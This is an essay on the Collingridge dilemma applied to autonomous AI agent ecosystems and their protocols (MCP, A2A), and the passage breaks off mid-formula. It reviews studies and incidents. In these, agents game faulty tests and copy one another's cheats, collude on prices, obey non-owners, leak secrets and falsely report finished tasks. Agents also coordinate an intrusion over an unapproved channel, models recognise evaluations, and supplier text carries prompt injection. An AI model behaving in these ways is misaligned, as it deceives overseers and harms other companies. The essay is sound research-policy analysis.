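# The Collingridge dilemma in ecosystems of autonomous AI agents

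## The dilemma and the agent systems it is applied to

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy at Aston University, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which has been a standard reference in debates about new technologies ever since. The dilemma now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Firms are starting to let these agents deal with one another through shared technical rules, which will become harder to change as firms rely on them more.

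### Collingridge's argument

According to Collingridge, avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing about them and being able to change the technology to prevent them. These two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

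Collingridge's example was the car in 1908. Makers and lawmakers could still have changed its design and use fairly easily, but they could not foresee air pollution, leaded petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the car's effects on social life. These effects are now obvious but very hard to change.

The parliamentary record of that year complicates the example and makes it more useful. The House of Lords debated motor cars on 29 July 1908, two years after a Royal Commission had reported on them, and the speeches in Hansard (1908) describe many harms. Lord Willoughby complained mainly about dust, which spoiled market gardeners' produce and smothered roadside cottagers on Sunday afternoons. He had counted 932 accidents and 215 deaths in the newspapers of 1907, he regretted the effect on horse-breeding, and he proposed banning the horn so that drivers would have to slow down. Apart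 from accidents, the worries of 1908 had little in common with the list that Collingridge could draw up seventy years later.

Control was also harder than the example supposes. Willoughby thought the twenty-mile-an-hour speed limit had proved impossible to enforce on open roads, and that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them". Lord Montagu, a keen motorist, put the number of cars in the country at about 60,000 and was already warning that drastic legislation would hurt workers and capital in a growing trade. Some knowledge and some resistance therefore already existed in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which makes it harder to use his argument to time an intervention.

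Collingridge never wrote the argument out in the strict form of a dilemma. Croy did so twice. One version turns on the stage that the technology has reached. The other turns on what the would-be controller does, and is handier for someone who has to act:

1. Whoever tries to control a technology either predicts its effects early or reacts to the effects as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails, because it is unreliable.
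3. Reaction fails, because the developed technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt fails, through unreliable prediction or through rigidity.

Line 2 is what Collingridge called the prediction horn, and line 3 the control horn. Logicians call the pattern a constructive dilemma (P or Q; if P then R; if Q then S; therefore R or S). It is valid, so anyone who thinks people sometimes manage to control a technology has to reject one of the first three lines. Forecasters dispute line 2, and Collingridge himself disputed line 3. Croy disputes line 1, arguing that prediction comes in degrees and that many technologies fall between hopeless ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

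Collingridge did not choose line 2 because he held that people deciding about a new technology cannot list the possible states of the world. Decision theory normally starts from such a list. The decision-maker gives each state *s* a probability *p(s)*, gives each option *a* a value *u(a, s)* in each state, and picks the option with the highest expected value, Σ *p(s)u(a, s)*. This is a decision under risk, and the method works well for an insurer with a century of records. Collingridge called deciding without the list decision under ignorance. If a planner in 1908 leaves air pollution out of the states, the sum comes out wrong, and the planner cannot tell by how much. Adding a state for "something nobody has thought of" does not help much, since nobody knows what value to give it.

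Collingridge's argument drew on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never establish them. Collingridge took the same view of decisions. He argued that no amount of analysis can justify a decision in advance, so it is sensible to make decisions in a way that lets people discover mistakes and undo them.

### What the dilemma does not show

Collingridge called control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for cases where it works. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson grants that the starkest reading of the dilemma makes all control futile, but argues that historical experience refutes that reading. One of his cases is the car, which societies began to clean up only after putting millions of dirty cars on the road, and against organised resistance. He adds that catching up afterwards counts as success only if the damage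 done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

The Collingridge dilemma does not itself call for early regulation, though many people read it that way. The best-known version of this reading comes from Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst who is wary of such regulation. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he treats the dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law, with an implicit solution: pre-emptive control while the technology is young and manageable. He links it to the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that innovations should wait until their developers can prove them harmless. One of his examples is the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who has argued for "upstream" management of technologies before they become entrenched.

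As an account of how people use the dilemma, this seems fair. As an account of the dilemma it leaves out the prediction horn. To restrict the right thing early, a regulator has to know what the right thing is, and line 2 denies exactly that. A Parliament determined to get ahead of the car in 1908 might well have banned the horn. (A blanket ban escapes this objection, since it needs no list of harms. But it sacrifices benefits that nobody can estimate, and it stops the use from which people would have learned.)

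Collingridge recommended making technologies less rigid instead of trying to predict their effects better. How rigid a technology becomes depends partly on how people build it, so he favored decisions that they can correct quickly and cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. (AI researchers use the word in a different sense, for an AI system's disposition to accept correction.) By contrast, the British government's spokesman in the Lords hoped in 1908 that delay would bring more general agreement, so that the new law, once passed, would be permanent and need no continual tinkering.

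This second half of Collingridge's work has had far fewer readers than the first. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) reviewed the literature on "responsible innovation", a research policy movement that draws heavily on his work. They found that its writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less deeply with the rest of his argument. When these writers discuss corrigibility, they often reduce it to monitoring for errors. They mostly leave out his other proposals, such as keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic.

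There is a serious objection to this remedy. Changeability costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. Croy points out that the right amount depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. A developer in total ignorance might as well pick a path at random. The objection seems right against a rule of always choosing the more changeable option. It is less effective against Croy's own, weaker conclusion that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct, and that the case for spending more on changeability grows as people learn which failures to expect.

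### A purchasing agent and what it runs on

An agent ecosystem consists of many agents with different owners, together with the tools, services and rules through which they interact. Suppose an employee at an office chair company tells a purchasing agent to order 2,000 castors for delivery by the end of the month, sets a maximum price, and turns to other work.

The purchasing agent is a language model with software around it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's industry department, describe how such an agent works as a loop: plan a step, act through a tool, observe the outcome, repeat. The model does the planning. A piece of software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. Further software, the scaffold,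 gives the model access to particular tools or to a memory. ("Planning" and "negotiating" describe patterns of output here. Reid and colleagues use such words without implying humanlike understanding or intent.)

The agent first checks the stock database and the list of approved suppliers. It accesses both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Each tool is reached through an MCP server, a program that presents the tool's functions in a standard form. Without such a standard, engineers have to write and maintain a separate connection for every tool.

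The castors come from another company, whose sales agent runs on a different model and different software. The purchasing agent communicates with it through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that agents find each other through an Agent Card, then delegate tasks and exchange results over HTTP, the protocol that carries ordinary web pages. The card is a published description of what an agent does and how to reach it. The purchasing agent reads the supplier's card, opens a task asking for a quotation, receives a price, asks for a lower one, and gets a revised offer. Meanwhile, the sales agent may be consulting its own warehouse records through MCP. The protocol's documentation, *A2A and MCP*, recommends using A2A between agents and MCP between each agent and its own tools.

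The buyer's side sees very little of how the supplier's agent reached its price. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A as giving the client a fixed way to hand over a task and track it, while the remote agent may use private information and internal tools that the client never sees. This is convenient for commerce because neither company has to open its systems to the other, but it also means that neither can observe the whole transaction.

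The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025, according to the developer guide *A2A vs MCP*. Neither company now runs its protocol alone, because both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. A2A's maintainers announced its move there in *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

Before it accepts the order, the supplier will want to know whom the purchasing agent acts for and whether that agent may spend the money. The MCP and A2A protocols define how an agent presents its credentials, but the companies must settle who should hold which credentials. *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, describes how each protocol handles authorisation. MCP ties each access token, a kind of digital pass, to a single server and forbids that server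 to forward it elsewhere. Under A2A, a task can stop with a notice that it needs authorisation, and the client must then obtain the credential outside the protocol.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose filling part of this gap with "identity binding", a reliable link between an agent, or its actions, and a person or company with legal standing. They compare it to a car's number plate, which British law already required by 1908. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit.

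The agent then pays through a payment service that both companies accept, receives the confirmation, and updates the stock record. Payment systems and identity registries are part of what Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure, the systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which manage the flow of traffic rather than changing individual drivers as driver training does.

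| Layer | Its part in the castor order | Who can change it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the plan and the wording of each offer | The company that trained it |
| Agent software | Runs the loop, limits actions, asks for approval | The chair maker or its software supplier |
| Tool protocol (MCP) | Connects the agent to stock and supplier records | The protocol's maintainers |
| Agent-to-agent protocol (A2A) | Carries the request, the offers and the result | The protocol's maintainers |
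| Identity | Ties the agent to the chair maker | Identity providers, the two companies, lawmakers |
| Payment | Moves the money | Banks, payment firms, financial regulators |

Few companies buy parts this way yet. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, they found mostly agents that help staff internally and tightly restricted agents that serve customers. In mid-2026, systems of deliberately connected agents were rare. MCP is more widely adopted, and CBINEWS lists half a dozen popular coding tools with it built in. The layers in the table are therefore at different stages of Collingridge's dilemma, so a regulator who asks whether it is still early has to specify which layer.

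### Who has to decide

As the organisation that deploys an agent, the chair maker can change the most and do it fastest. It chooses the model and the tools, sets the spending limit, decides which orders need a human signature, and can switch the agent off at any time. But it has no control beyond its own organisation. Reid and colleagues build their framework on this point. An organisation that governs every agent can impose whatever controls it likes. Organisations that share a platform depend on its common rules, and on the open internet there may be no common rules at all. If trouble arises from how thousands of purchasing agents and sales agents respond to one another, the chair maker cannot fix it by changing its own software settings.

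Standards bodies, including the maintainers of MCP and A2A, work on the rules that apply between companies. They can decide what an Agent Card must contain, how an agent proves its authority, and what a transaction record looks like. But adoption is voluntary, so companies can stay on an old version even after the standards body publishes a better one.

A regulator can impose rules on companies that would never adopt them voluntarily. It can require that a person or firm be responsible for each agent, decide who bears the loss when an agent orders 20,000 castors by mistake, or make companies keep records and report incidents. But it works more slowly than the other two, and its authority ends at a border that the agents' messages constantly cross. It also seldom writes the software itself, so a law requiring every order to name the responsible company would accomplish little until the protocol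 had a standard field for the name and the chair maker's software filled it in.

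## Finding out the effects of agent ecosystems before they are widely used

The chair maker, the standards body and the regulator can act early only against harms that they foresee. Some harms from agents are easy to foresee. Anyone who has run an accounts department could predict that a purchasing agent might pay a fraudulent invoice. It is much harder to predict what will happen when thousands of purchasing agents and sales agents respond to one another, and suppliers reorganize their businesses around them. Someone who has to decide early should begin by separating what people can already predict from what only experiments or experience can show.

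### Familiar and unfamiliar ways of doing harm

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews about forty years of environmental and safety risks and identifies six loose, overlapping types, three that industrial democracies managed well and three that they managed badly. For each, he asks how much people knew about the risk and how much power they had to control it. His most useful conclusion for forecasters is that a new way of causing harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. A new engine's exhaust, for example, can consist of gases that chemists already know well.

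The last column of this table applies his types to agents.

| Type of risk | Parson's examples | Why control went well or badly | Where it appears with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism (managed well) | Pollutants from combustion | People could measure the harmful flows | Fraud, overspending, most outages |
| Precaution built into the system (managed well) | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Competent operators, several layers of backup | Payment networks |
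| Extreme risks from research (managed well) | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Funders could halt the work | Experiments inside AI companies, in part |
| Newly discovered mechanism (managed badly) | Smog, ozone depletion | Products were already in wide use | Commands hidden in a supplier's text |
| Effects that depend on people's responses (managed badly) | Smartphones and driving | Behaviour is hard to predict and to police | Races to reply first, matched prices |
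| Loosely defined technology (managed badly) | AI, nanotechnology | One name covers very different things | "Agents" as a target for rules |

Fraud belongs in the top row. Suppliers sent false invoices long before computers existed, and if one sends a false invoice to the purchasing agent, the chair maker can respond with long-established measures: checking who the supplier is, capping the amount, and asking for a second signature.

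Most outages belong there too, although agents can cause them in unexpected ways. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and could not coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system thirty times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Overload is a well-known cause of outages, but few engineers would have predicted that the agents would all choose the same bad tactic.

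Parson attributes the good safety record of aviation and nuclear power partly to competent organisations running a limited number of facilities to common designs. These organisations can build in backup even where nobody can calculate the risk well. Payment networks are similarly concentrated, but agents are not, because almost anyone can deploy one. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can do so without a risk department to slow them down. Research on agents only partly resembles early research on recombinant DNA, where scientists paused some work while they assessed the danger and governments had influence through public funding. A few AI companies try out the most advanced agents first, but they use their own money, so governments lack that influence.

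Prompt injection is the clearest case of a new mechanism. An agent reads a supplier's product description for information, but if the description contains a command, the underlying model may obey it. The harm may be an ordinary one, such as a diverted order, but safeguards written for human buyers do not prevent it, because a human buyer who reads "always choose this supplier" does not mistake it for an instruction from their employer.

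Effects that depend on how people or software respond to a technology are harder still to find out in advance. Parson's examples are about people. Smartphones, for instance, changed how people drive, which nobody could have discovered by inspecting the phone. In an agent ecosystem, software responds to other software, and then people respond to the results. The breadth of the word "agent" adds another difficulty, because a rule for agents would cover both a customer-service program that can only look up a delivery date and a program that can spend money without approval.

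Harms with familiar mechanisms can be listed now. Identifying the rest requires evidence from testing one agent, simulating many, running a limited pilot or reading reports of what has gone wrong elsewhere. Each of these methods is more realistic than the one before, but its results come later.

### Testing one agent

The chair maker can give its purchasing agent a thousand invented orders and check whether it stays under the price limit, asks for approval when it should, and rejects a supplier with forged credentials. The test is cheap and repeatable, and it catches many faults before the agent spends any money.

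A tester can extend the method by scripting the other parties. Anthropic had one agent make a series of choices, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions between them. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 0.85. A company could run a similar test on its purchasing agent, with scripted suppliers in place of scouts, to measure how easily false claims mislead it.

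However, scripted parties do not react as real ones would, and agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system. Reid and colleagues add that the resulting failures often develop over time, so tests that use single questions and answers generally will not reveal them.

Anthropic compared single agents with groups of agents on decisions about hiring, investment and buying property. A single agent with all the facts picked the right option almost every time, whichever model it ran. The researchers then divided the facts among four agents. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85% of cases, while groups running the other models did so in between 17% and 36%. Testing only single agents would not have revealed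 how often the groups chose wrongly.

### Simulating a population

A simulation puts many agents into an artificial market or workplace and lets them interact. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at Microsoft, in which buying agents choose among offers from selling agents, a situation much like the chair maker's.

Each customer's agent received a request, such as finding a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The team ran one version of it with Mexican restaurants and another with contractors. They repeated every experiment five times, using models from several companies.

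The study scored each purchase as U = V × F − P, where V is the value to the customer of a fully met request, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. V was set at twice the average price of the items. So if a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $10 for exactly the right one gains $10, and a customer who asked for live music but pays $8 at a restaurant without it loses $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of U over all purchases.

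When the agents received the three best-matching businesses at the start, those running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and longer lists of search results reduced welfare further. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 (which the team ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

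The order in which offers arrived had an even larger effect. Agents took the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the ratio was lower in their mildest case. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Position in the search results made little difference to the leading models. The agents seem to have accepted the first tolerable offer without waiting to compare it with others.

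A chair maker can act on this at once, by having its software hold every payment until three quotations have come in. The larger prediction is less secure. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to compete on speed of reply at the expense of quality and price. That is plausible, but their market could not test it, because the businesses in it did not learn from lost sales and the customers did not learn from bad purchases. The experiment therefore measured the habit of the agents and left the response of firms to conjecture. (The models date from 2024 and 2025, so a company would also need to measure the habit again in the model that it plans to use.)

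Agents can also change one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads between coding agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the design, sample size and main analysis of each experiment.

Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to get round the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

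When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to find out how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, this time without marks. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share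 that cheated after three rounds was 12%.

The experiments show that a model can follow a rule when alone and break it among other agents, with the same weights and the same prohibition in its instructions. A regulator who certifies agents one at a time would miss this. The percentages are not a forecast for purchasing agents, however. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and four fifths of the agents ran a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and on a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The agents also worked in teams that shared their code, whereas the chair maker and its competitors may never see each other's orders.

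Sales agents can also stop competing with one another. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each seeking its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny. If sales agents behaved this way, the castor buyer would see several quotations that looked independent but had no competition among them.

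All such simulations must leave a lot out. Reid and colleagues explain that the number of possible states of the system grows combinatorially with the number of agents. The same starting point can also lead to different outcomes, so researchers have to repeat their runs, and the agents adapt to one another. To keep the work manageable, researchers simplify the simulation, which widens the gap between it and real use. A simulation also contains only what its builders thought of. Magentic Marketplace had no refunds, for example, so no agent in it could abuse a refund policy. Like the planner in Collingridge's account of decision under ignorance, the designer of a simulation cannot list every possible state in advance.

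### Running a limited pilot

A pilot involves real people and real goods while keeping the possible damage small. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told an interviewing program what they wanted to sell and buy, and the company gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

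The company ran the same market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from only one run. In two of the other runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, a seller represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12, so these differences matter. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair.

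A simulated market with invented customers could have revealed the price difference, but it could not have shown that real people fail to notice it. The second finding may matter more to a regulator, because an agency that relies on complaints would not hear about the problem. Pilots also produce surprises that nobody would have thought to simulate, such as an agent buying its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

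The traders in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered, and nobody was trying to steal from them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot in which twenty researchers deliberately tried to break a handful of agents. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory, and could run commands on their own machines. In the eleven resulting case studies, some agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

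Shapira and colleagues observe that one counterexample is enough to prove that a weakness exists. A hostile pilot is therefore an efficient way to find problems that nobody had listed, but a company cannot use it to estimate how often they will occur. The agents also got stuck frequently, and people started most of their actions, so the trial provided little evidence of how more independent agents would behave.

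Pilots of this size are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If one deal in 10,000 goes badly wrong and failures are independent of one another, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* deals is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For 186 deals, that is less than 2%. The company would need about 30,000 deals to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Assuming that failures are independent is also optimistic, because copies of the same model tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If one purchasing agent mishandles an unusual invoice, others running the same model probably will too. A pilot that doesn't include such an invoice will show no failures. They will then occur together once thousands of companies are using the agent. A pilot without failures may still help someone decide whether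 to wait, but it is weak evidence that rare failures are absent.

### Reading incident reports

Incident reports describe systems in operation, where outsiders face real consequences, and can include events that no tester had imagined. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR (2026), agents at OpenAI used an unapproved shared message board in July 2026 to coordinate a multi-day intrusion into another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI monitoring tool raised the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

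A tester who examines only the channels in a system's design will not discover a channel that the agents have set up for themselves. The developer had the best access to its agents' logs, but the injured party was the first to report a problem. A regulator who takes reports only from companies that run agents would sometimes learn of problems late, so regulators should also take reports from companies affected by agents.

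Few incidents become public. Reid and colleagues find that the main databases record only publicly known harms, and that companies keep quiet to protect their reputations. As a result, the databases underrepresent the failures that companies catch internally, which are the ones that would help others most. Reports of dramatic failures also don't show how common such failures are. Ten reports of agents overspending would imply a much higher failure rate in a thousand purchases than in a billion, but companies seldom publish the total number of purchases.

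The usual complaint about incident reports, that they come too late, after the technology has spread, applies to only some layers of agent ecosystems. Reports about interactions between agents still come early, but reports about connections between agents and tools reach companies that have already built on MCP.

### Does it help that agents can be copied?

Researchers can copy an agent exactly, keep every message, restart the whole group from the same point and change one sentence to see what difference it makes. This is a little like running the twentieth century twice, once with leaded petrol and once without, which a planner in 1908 could not do.

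In Project Deal, one participant's agent sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer in two of the parallel runs. The bike sold for $38 when the seller's agent ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus. Human traders could not have repeated the sale so exactly, because the seller would have remembered the first price.

Vaid used the same possibility to look for causes. In the team experiments, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. This was higher than the 7% among lone agents because of one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

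Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different marks beside it. Adding one line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. This gives designers of shared workspaces for agents reason to think that rejecting bad work is not enough while other agents can still read it. Most companies have not yet built such workspaces, so this is the kind of early knowledge that Collingridge thought people would lack.

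The difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, is less severe for agent ecosystems. Parson found it hard to foresee effects that depend on people's responses, because those responses emerge only after people have lived with the technology for years. In an agent ecosystem, part of the response comes from software, which a researcher can sample in an afternoon. The rest still comes from suppliers, customers and criminals, whom researchers cannot copy or restart.

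Even the part that comes from software carries over to the market less well than it seems to, because the agents in an experiment are seldom the ones that will later meet there. The number of agents alone can change the result. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had identical agents try to settle on one of two words, a standard game for studying conventions. To make large populations practical to simulate, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory of past rounds, then ran simulations from those probabilities. For one pair of words, agents running Meta's Llama model preferred one word individually, but groups reversed that preference only from six agents upwards, so an experiment that stopped at four would have missed the reversal. For another model and another pair,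 group size continued to affect the result up to about 10,000 agents.

Large groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which varied with the model and the words, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This helps forecasters who can simulate enough agents, though Flint and colleagues studied only groups in which every agent ran the same model. Size does not seem to make groups safer. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) compared groups of between 20 and 500 agents. They found that the majority's influence stayed level or grew slightly with size, and concluded that larger groups are probably at least as prone to collective misalignment as smaller ones.

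The effects also depend on which models interact. In Project Deal, the average price was $18.63 when Opus agents dealt with each other and $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent. The chair maker can choose its own model but not its suppliers', and every new release changes the mix. Anthropic had three agents translate the same program into three different languages without telling them about one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. Rankings of models are also unstable. Vaid's Claude agents never cheated, but in work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

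Another problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' areas under the ROC curve were between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. This measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Of each company's models, the newest scored highest.

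That measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little effect on what they did. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

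This doubt affects some results more than others. A market of invented restaurants can probably still measure a model's habit of taking the first offer, because the model has no obvious reason to hide it. Good behaviour in a simulated test of cheating or price-fixing is weaker evidence, because the model might gain something by looking honest. Bad behaviour in such a test is more informative, though Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly because it detects that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences.

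Reid and colleagues recommend testing in steps, starting with a few agents and a few permitted actions in a closed environment and adding more of each as confidence in the controls grows. The chair maker could follow Vaid in writing down what it expects before each step. It could vary the number of agents and the models they run, then compare the simulation with the pilot's logs. If the purchasing agents take the first offer in both, the company has a forecast it can act on. If they do so only in the simulation, the company has found a fault in its method while few orders depend on it. Suppliers will take longer to adjust than any pilot lasts, so until many buyers use agents, the company can only guess whether suppliers will race to reply first.

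## Measuring how hard agent infrastructure has become to change

While a regulator waits to learn how suppliers will respond to purchasing agents, companies keep connecting their systems to MCP, and each connection makes the protocol a little harder to change. Collingridge called this process entrenchment. Dependencies grow around a technology until changing it means changing many other things too. How long anyone can safely wait depends on how entrenched the technology is, and some layers of agent infrastructure are much more entrenched than others.

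### What makes a technology hard to change

Interdependence is the most direct reason agent infrastructure becomes hard to change. Suppose the chair maker connects its purchasing agent to the stock database, the supplier list and the accounts system through three MCP servers. The accounts department then bases its monthly checks on the records these connections produce, and the auditors base their own checks on the accounts department's. Replacing the protocol would now disrupt the work of accountants and auditors who have never heard of it.

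The next cause is network effects, a concept from economics. A castor supplier gains more from publishing an MCP server when thousands of buyers' agents can use it, and buyers gain more from MCP when many suppliers have published one. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that agent protocols share this property with internet protocols. Nobody has to follow the specification, but everyone gains from doing what the others do, so whoever writes it has considerable power without formal authority.

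The chair maker's existing MCP connections give it a reason to stay with MCP, because they go on working at little extra cost, whereas it would have to pay for new ones. The money already spent on them is a sunk cost, which in principle should not affect the decision. Collingridge was most concerned about very large investments. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. Agent protocols show few of these signs, since an MCP server is a small program that its owner can rewrite or delete. MCP is hard to change because there are so many of these programs.

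Habits and skills also make a protocol harder to replace. An engineer who has built ten MCP servers will probably build the eleventh without looking at alternatives. Coding agents may reinforce the habit. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) detected AI assistance in 62% of public MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% of those created in January 2025. If models write most fluently in formats that were common in their training data, they will tend to favour whichever protocol was already ahead, though this is conjecture.

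Collingridge also blamed competition, because rivals tend to rush to develop the same technology instead of looking for alternatives. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that the makers of the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the animation program Cinema 4D both added built-in MCP servers in September 2026. A software company whose competitors offer that connection has little reason to wait for a better protocol. Collingridge described a related trap in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners build power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand, customers use more power because it is plentiful, and the extra demand then seems to confirm the forecast. Companies that add MCP servers just in case agents become important may be doing something similar, since each server makes agents more useful and so attracts more users to them.

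Finally, some people have an interest in keeping things as they are. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts both MCP and A2A, had 305 member organisations by October. Membership is poor evidence that a company would resist change, and many members presumably joined to improve the protocols. Collingridge worried that experts tied to an entrenched technology become dogmatic about it, and that a few of them can dominate a field. In one of his cases, the findings of the leading authority on lead in the 1930s determined a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. A regulator who wants an independent opinion on a change to MCP may find that most people qualified to give one have built products on the protocol.

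### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Economists call this kind of entrenchment lock-in. W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model of it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter checks how many others use each technology, picks the one worth more to them, and keeps it.

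Let *m* be the number who already use A and *n* the number who use B. To the next adopter,

- A is worth *a* + *rm*
- B is worth *b* + *rn*

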